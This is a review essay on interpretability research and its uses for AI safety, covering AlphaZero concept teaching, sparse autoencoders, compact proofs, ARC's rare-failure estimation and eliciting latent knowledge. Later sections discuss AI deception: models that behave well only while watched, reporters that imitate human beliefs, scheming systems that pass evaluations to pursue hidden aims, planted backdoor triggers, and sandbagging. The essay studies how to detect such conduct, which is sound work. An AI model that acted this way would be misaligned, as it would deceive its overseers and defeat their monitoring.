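In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. They looked for directions in its internal variables that corresponded to plans over several moves, using an L1 penalty to keep each direction simple. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that matched AlphaZero's games better than human games.

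Four grandmasters then tried puzzles for three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations for the same puzzles. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured how well the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero's moves. The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of puzzles, assuming 12 or 16 in each test.

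| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where a human would have put it at once. The pawn's new position weakened the opponent's defence and later made a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had missed this, but called the idea "clever" after seeing the calculations.

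This is encouraging, because nobody had trained AlphaZero to be readable and some of its concepts seemed new even to experts. But all four grandmasters received the same teaching, so we can't separate its effect from that of practice or of easier puzzles in the second test, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty varied. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and they still missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time.

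The grandmasters learned from examples without a written definition, which is also how people acquire most expert intuition. People can therefore learn a concept that isn't readable in the way Ruthenis wants.

### New concepts and longer rules

Compression shortens a text by defining a term once and reusing it afterwards. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested whether this makes rules easier to use. They recruited 900 people online and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long over an answer. Participants used short sets of rules to choose food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew.

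Some rules contained compound conditions, such as "windy and either cold or sunny", which appeared more than once. In one version, the researchers wrote these conditions out in full each time. In the other, they defined each one separately under a name and used that name in the rules. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Food, seconds | Medicine, seconds |
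|---|---|---|
| One more compound condition | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the conditions instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more line of rules | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's answer | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance, and length had a statistically reliable effect in only one of the two settings. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed.

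These results complicate the compression argument. Repetition hardly slowed people down, but removing it can require names and definitions, which slowed them down considerably. A penalty on length could therefore replace complexity that people handle easily with complexity they find harder.

However, participants saw each name in only a small set of rules before moving on to a different alien. People who learn the word "infection" use it for the rest of their lives, so it soon saves them more effort than it took to learn. Lage and colleagues also mention earlier work in which people were sometimes faster with intermediate concepts they recognised. The experiment suggests that a model with thousands of unfamiliar terms would be slow to read at first, but it didn't measure how much a reader would gain after months of study.

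### Seeing a simple model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, using models that predict apartment prices. They compared a formula that used two features of an apartment with one that used eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its inputs and prediction. The two formulas gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they saw.

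In the first two experiments, seeing a model's formula helped people guess its predictions only when the model was simple. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worse than people who saw no formula.

People who saw the simple formula didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the model, which was more accurate than they were.

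The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people had to estimate every price before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, but not among people who were warned that the apartment was unusual.

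Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people missed the odd combination of rooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. But the researchers had used the visible formula themselves to find apartments that it would overprice. A readable model can therefore help someone looking for its mistakes, while distracting someone working through a list of apartments.

Both studies used rules that fit on a screen, and most participants weren't experts, so the results may not apply to specialists reading a large network. But they show that even in very small models, shortness, ease of prediction and ease of spotting errors don't always go together.

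### Categories with different centres

A person who reads the word "bird" in a model's description will expect the model to use the concept roughly as people do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with human ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s. The ratings covered 1,049 items in 34 categories and showed, for example, that people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

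The models' internal variables separated the categories fairly well. When Shani and colleagues grouped the items by similarity, agreement with the human categories was about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. This is further evidence that scale alone doesn't bring a network closer to human concepts.

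Agreement about which members of a category are typical was much weaker. The correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. A person might correctly identify a network's variable for birds and still be wrong about how strongly it responds to a penguin. The test was fairly crude, since it compared each word only with the name of its category, and a network could store typicality in some other form.

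Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score adds the information that a grouping keeps about individual items to the spread of items within each group. Putting 16 words into four groups of four, for example, keeps 2 of the 4 bits needed to identify a word. Lower scores are better, and the models' groupings scored lower than the human categories.

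This comparison favours the models. Shani and colleagues measured spread by distances between the models' internal variables, and they formed the models' groups with a method that looks for small spread. The people in the 1970s studies weren't trying to minimise those distances. The lower scores therefore show that human categories don't minimise this measure, but not that human concepts are inefficient. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's score and its results on a standard test of knowledge.

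### Shortening the explanation instead of the model

A trainer could leave the model unchanged and penalise the length of an explanation of it. The model would lose no accuracy, and people would read the explanation. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies this idea to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept.

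Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to use as few features at a time as possible. In the extreme case, the dictionary would have a separate feature for every possible text, so only one would be active at a time. It would be useless as an explanation because it would just list the cases.

Ayonrinde and colleagues count bits instead. If an autoencoder uses L features at a time from a dictionary of D, and the strength of each takes B bits to record, then describing the activity for one token takes at most about

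L × (B + log₂ D) bits

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify each active feature, so it grows with the size of the dictionary. One published autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model, uses 65 features at a time from a dictionary of 25,000. With 7 bits for each feature's strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 internal values directly would take 5,376 bits but would be exact, whereas the autoencoder accounts for 93% of their variation.

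Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the extreme dictionary, which has one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Their formula gives only about 2,006 bits, 7 for the strength and 1,999 to identify the entry. The ordinary autoencoder still needs fewer bits, but the difference is much smaller.

The formula leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary, on the grounds that they become negligible with enough data. This is reasonable for the GPT-2 autoencoder. Its dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, and if each takes 7 bits, then after about 34,000 tokens the encoding has saved as many bits as the dictionary takes up. It isn't reasonable for the extreme dictionary, because the number of entries has more than 600 digits. A person reading an explanation also has to learn the dictionary, however many tokens the dictionary describes.

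Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on images of handwritten digits. They compared autoencoders that reconstructed the images equally well and chose the one with the shortest description. Its features looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits, which are probably the parts a person would choose. Autoencoders with more features active at a time had features that looked like small fragments or blurs, while those with fewer had features close to whole digits from the training set.

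Counting bits also helps decide when a combination of concepts should have its own feature. Suppose 10% of texts are in French and 10% are about law, independently of each other. Describing which of these two features are active takes 0.94 bits per text on average. Adding a third feature for French legal texts, and using the other two only for the remaining cases, takes 0.95 bits. The two-feature description is slightly shorter, although the three-feature one has fewer features active on average. If 9% of texts were both French and legal, adding the combined feature would shorten the description from 0.94 to 0.60 bits.

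A hierarchy can save bits too. If 20% of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.94 bits per text. Recording whether there is an animal and, if there is one, whether it is a bird takes 0.92 bits. In this small case, compression favours the layered concepts that Ruthenis expects.

As well as a short code, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people can understand several features together just by understanding each one separately. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn how every pair interacts. A code whose features depended on one another in complicated ways would fail this requirement, even if it were shorter.

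They suggest that description length could reduce the need for human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect, but they didn't test whether people found the shorter explanations easier to use. Lage and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that people would. A hierarchy saves bits by defining some concepts in terms of others, and such definitions made people slower.

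## Uses in safety that do not need human understanding

A machine may have no trouble with a definition that slows people down. Researchers have proposed several safety tools that analyse a network or its behaviour and produce an answer, such as a forecast, a guarantee or an alarm, that people can act on without following the network's reasoning. A simple representation might make these tools work better even if nobody can read it.

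### Recovering a world model from behaviour

An agent can reach its goals reliably only if its choices fit how the world responds to them, so those choices contain information about the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this under three conditions.

1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one in full. Every state can be reached from every other. There are at least two actions, and their effects have fixed probabilities.
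2. The agent follows a fixed rule that gives one action for each history and goal.
3. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

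|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent that handles 51 sub-goals as well as possible gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. An agent with half the best possible success rate gives the same accuracy if it can handle 101 sub-goals.

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. An investigator gives it a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can press a green button and then get at most r openings in 100 pushes, or press a red button and then get more than r. A capable robot presses red when r is 10 and green when r is 50, and it switches near r = 30. The investigator can infer the door's behaviour from the switch, without looking inside the robot.

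The input is the agent's choices when given a series of goals, and the output is a table of probabilities. The agent's complexity doesn't appear in the theorem, so a complex agent and a simple one that make the same choices give the same table. A cost penalty on the agent wouldn't make the table more accurate or shorter.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, the error can be 0.02, twice P. Reducing the error to a tenth of P would take goals with nearly 20,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect agent reveals nothing about these probabilities if it pursues only immediate outcomes.

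They tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the third condition, but the average error of the recovered table still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The procedure can therefore work even when agents are somewhat incompetent. An agent that deliberately hid its abilities would be a harder case, because its choices would no longer show which outcome was more likely.

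The theorem covers only fully observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents. In both cases the table describes how the world works but not what the agent is trying to do. It could help someone check whether a proposed plan is dangerous, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent had a dangerous plan.

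### Proofs about a particular network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) look for guarantees about the network itself. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their method uses a network's weights and an account of how the network works to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

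The most direct proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences of four numbers. There are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of ten numbers, so this approach soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by working out what the networks do. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, then copies the number that gets the most attention. One proof uses only the separate paths that information takes through the network. It shows that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers each, it must be right on the others too. Shorter proofs also use the attention pattern. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with a proof's length measured as the number of operations needed to compute its guarantee.

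| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the networks made the proof up to 67 million times shorter, but the guarantee of their accuracy became much weaker, even though their real accuracy was 99.9% throughout. A short proof simplifies the network, so it has to assume that everything it leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible.

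These assumptions add up quickly. Suppose ten parts of a network each add a random error of +0.1 or −0.1. The errors mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.3 in size. Unless a proof can show that they cancel, it has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that this cancellation often has no short explanation, which would be a serious obstacle for larger networks.

The networks' attention scores came almost entirely from one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, and this kind of simplicity did help. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks in which the pattern was more dominant. A penalty on total length wouldn't necessarily produce such a pattern, because a short program can also generate weights without one.

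A machine can check a compact proof about a network, so the person relying on the proof doesn't need to understand the network. But people had to understand the networks to write these proofs, so only the final user can do without that understanding, unless a machine can learn to write the proofs.

Later researchers have used the method to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how the strength of the guarantee measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. In 2024, Jason Gross and three other researchers applied this test to the disputed networks that learn operations from abstract algebra. Their new explanation gave a proof about three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the two earlier explanations.

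### Estimating failures too rare to test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It helped fund Gross and colleagues' research, but now looks for accurate estimates instead of proofs. Someone making an estimate can assume that unrelated errors cancel until there is a reason to think they don't.

Such estimates could help with failures that are too rare to find by testing. If a system does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a developer who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing it.

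Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running inputs through it. Their method, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, starts with the distribution of possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, if a ReLU unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 samples would give this number with a typical error of 0.006. The inputs to later layers no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method also tracks numbers called cumulants, which include the mean, the variance and others that measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

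The tests used ordinary layered networks with random weights and 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that their method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough, though the proof requires smoother units than ReLU. *ARC's research agenda* reports that ARC has since opened a competition, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for estimating the output of random networks with eight layers of 256 units.

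The method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Using as much computing as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would almost always include no such event.

Trained networks are much harder, because training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't account for. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on earlier work with small trained transformers, Jacob Hilton of ARC reports that methods using a network's internals beat plain sampling, but that sampling inputs likely to cause the rare event worked better still. That requires finding such inputs first, which may be impossible if a system misbehaves only in response to a secret password.

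### Whether simplicity helps an estimator

Wu and colleagues' method works best on networks with random weights. These networks have about the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible, since random weights have almost no description shorter than the weights themselves, so low Kolmogorov complexity is not what makes a network easy to estimate. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, points out that any unusual property of a network lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. If a network's weights are easy to compress, they have some structure, and an estimate that treats them as random may be badly wrong.

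Winer thinks sophistication is a better measure. An object's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object is a typical member. Like epiplexity, it is low for a random string, because the string is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length. A network could be easy to estimate if it were a typical member of a set with a short description, even if its individual weights looked random.

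The description also has to be fast enough to use. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine, in principle, every weight in AlphaZero, but using this description would mean repeating all of AlphaZero's training. Winer suggests giving the estimator a series of descriptions, each longer and faster to use than the one before. A penalty on length alone would keep only the first, which is the slowest to use.

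ARC hopes to collect this information while a network trains. Its tools would detect new structure in the weights, turn it into advice for the estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the network to reduce that estimate. Winer gives a reason not to wait until training ends. Most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a finished network were scrambled like this, no one could find even a very simple computation inside it.

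Nobody would read the resulting advice. In a discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC replied in 2026 that a network with a trillion parameters might need an explanation of about the same size. A shorter explanation would be easier to find and use, but ARC's programme doesn't depend on one that a person could learn.

Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, sets out two bets behind this plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that machines can find explanations of a network about as easily as training finds the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary.

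### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An explanation could also help detect suspicious behaviour in a single case. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people monitor through a camera. During training, the diamond stays on screen because the system keeps thieves out. One day it stays on screen because somebody has put a photograph of it in front of the lens.

Mechanistic anomaly detection would start with an explanation of why the system succeeded during training, and raise an alarm if that explanation didn't account for the system's success on a new case. A person would then know that the case needed checking, without having to understand the explanation.

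This is still a hope. According to Winer, nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining why networks succeed at all. A detector would also have to ignore harmless changes in the explanation. For example, if a new type of lock keeps thieves out in an unfamiliar way, the explanation has changed but the diamond is still safe.

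David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, raises another problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and no calculation inside the model explains why. Any explanation of the model has to include some facts like this without explaining them. But if it also includes "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to" as an unexplained fact, it will fail to detect a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

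In its 2026 reply in the same discussion, ARC proposes that the explanation should assume only facts about the data, and that these facts should be as simple as possible. A few parameters are enough to record that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. Penalising the length of the assumed facts should therefore mean that good behaviour has to be explained rather than assumed. ARC hasn't tested this, because it can't yet explain trained networks even in settings without real-world data.

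### Charging a reporter for computation

People could also ask the system whether the diamond is still there. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied how to get an honest answer. They imagine a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show, and a second program, the reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's internal variables. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

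Two different kinds of reporter could pass this training. A translator finds the variable that tracks the diamond and reports its value. An imitator predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. Their answers agree whenever the person is right, so the training loss can't distinguish them. If the diamond is gone but a photograph of it covers the lens, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the imitator reports that it is there.

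Christiano and colleagues consider penalising the reporter's computation. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator may only have to look it up, while an imitator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. If both fit the training data equally well, and the translator takes 100 steps while the imitator takes 10,000, any positive penalty on steps favours the translator.

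Their counterexample is a predictor that models the world very differently from a person. It might track individual atoms, or concepts that no human language has a word for. The translator might then need a million steps to work out which of these variables correspond to a diamond in the vault. The imitator's work depends mainly on how people reason, so it would still need only 10,000 steps, and the same penalty would now select it.

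Penalising the reporter's length doesn't solve this, since a translation between very different models may also take a long program. The penalty works only if the predictor already represents something close to the human concept of a diamond. Natural latents would make that more likely, but a simple predictor with unfamiliar concepts could still need a long program to translate. For this use, it matters more that the predictor's concepts are familiar than that they are simple, even though no person has to read its variables.

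### Short programs that search

A simple system may also be dangerous. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that pressure for short descriptions can favour learned optimisers, which are trained systems that search through possible actions for one that scores well on an objective of their own. A general search procedure can be shorter to describe than the long list of separate rules it replaces. But the search has to run for every new input, so a penalty on running time can favour the rules.

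Suppose a delivery robot has to find its way to the depot in each of 10,000 towns. A route-finding program takes 5,000 bits and a million steps per trip, so a penalty on length favours it. A list of stored routes takes 2 million bits, or 200 per town, but only 100 steps per trip, so it does better when steps are penalised.

The searcher can also handle a town it has never seen, which is useful if it has the right objective. If every depot in training has a red roof, "find the depot" and "find a red roof" lead to the same trips there. The second objective may be shorter to write down and quicker to check, in which case a cost penalty would favour it. In a new town, the robot might then deliver to a red-roofed church instead of the depot.

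Hubinger and his co-authors give a similar example from evolution. A baby that cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out why a stubbed toe was bad for that aim, while a baby that disliked pain would not need that reasoning to avoid one. So although a time penalty makes search less likely, it can favour a crude objective in a system that does search.

The more serious worry is scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Christiano notes that a system that really aimed to be deployed as widely as possible would try to look well-behaved in every evaluation. Its low error would not be evidence against scheming. A cost penalty would remove the hidden aim only if a version without it predicted or acted equally well at a lower cost. In the discussion of Matolcsi's essay, one participant accepts that a preference for simplicity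 may explain why networks learn good models of the world, but adds that it "doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming".

The risk comes from tasks where the shortest program that does well works by searching, which is probably more common when the range of tasks is broad. Short programs are not more dangerous in general. For example, a short program that adds numbers by carrying has no objective to get wrong.

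### Whether usefulness is enough

Ruthenis argued in 2023 that people could align an AI system if they could read its model of the world, even while its plans and values stayed opaque. They could then define a training objective in terms of the diamond itself, so the system could no longer score well by fooling the camera. He expected the world model to be the easiest part to read because every other part of the system has to use it, so it probably has a consistent format.

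Critics replied that two agents with the same picture of the world can have completely different aims. Ruthenis agreed, but he wanted to build a new agent on the readable model rather than rely on the old agent's aims. His proposal requires people to find the right concept and know that they have found it, so it needs more human understanding than an alarm or an accuracy guarantee does, though much less than a full account of the system.

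The Google DeepMind team asks for even less understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task that stands in for a real safety problem and measuring progress on it. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when these fail. It also supports exploratory work that has a time limit and a task to test the result.

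The argument for this approach is that it lets researchers find out when they are wrong. Drori's small circuits looked like explanations but misdescribed the model. Researchers can test a probe for a hidden trigger by checking whether it detects the trigger on new examples, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone explains the network.

A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have forecast the effects of their theories before developing them. A field that funds only work with a visible payoff within ten years might never produce such a theory. This is a reason to support some open-ended research, but it doesn't help anyone decide which.

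*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that research on a model's internals takes extra work but, under the pragmatic approach, has to compete with methods that ignore the internals. Projects that teach researchers something about the model may therefore not survive unless they also improve a score. The essay also warns that tools that use one language model to describe another's internal activity in words may describe thoughts that the other model never had. Such a tool could do well on a test and still mislead the person relying on it.

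How much this matters depends on whether the test resembles the real danger. The researchers who trained probes to detect the 2024 trigger could check them because other researchers had planted the trigger and knew when it was active. Nobody has similar labelled examples for a scheme that a model developed by itself and has never acted on. Researchers can plant more realistic schemes and test against those, which is probably the best evidence available now. But a tool that finds every planted scheme could still miss one that works differently.

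Christiano thinks the underlying problem is that nobody can explain why neural networks work, so nobody knows which changes in their inputs will make them fail. He compares ARC's approach with the more ambitious kind of interpretability, but he wants gradient descent to find the explanations and other programs to use them. If he is right, safety may require a thorough explanation of a network, but not one that a person can read.
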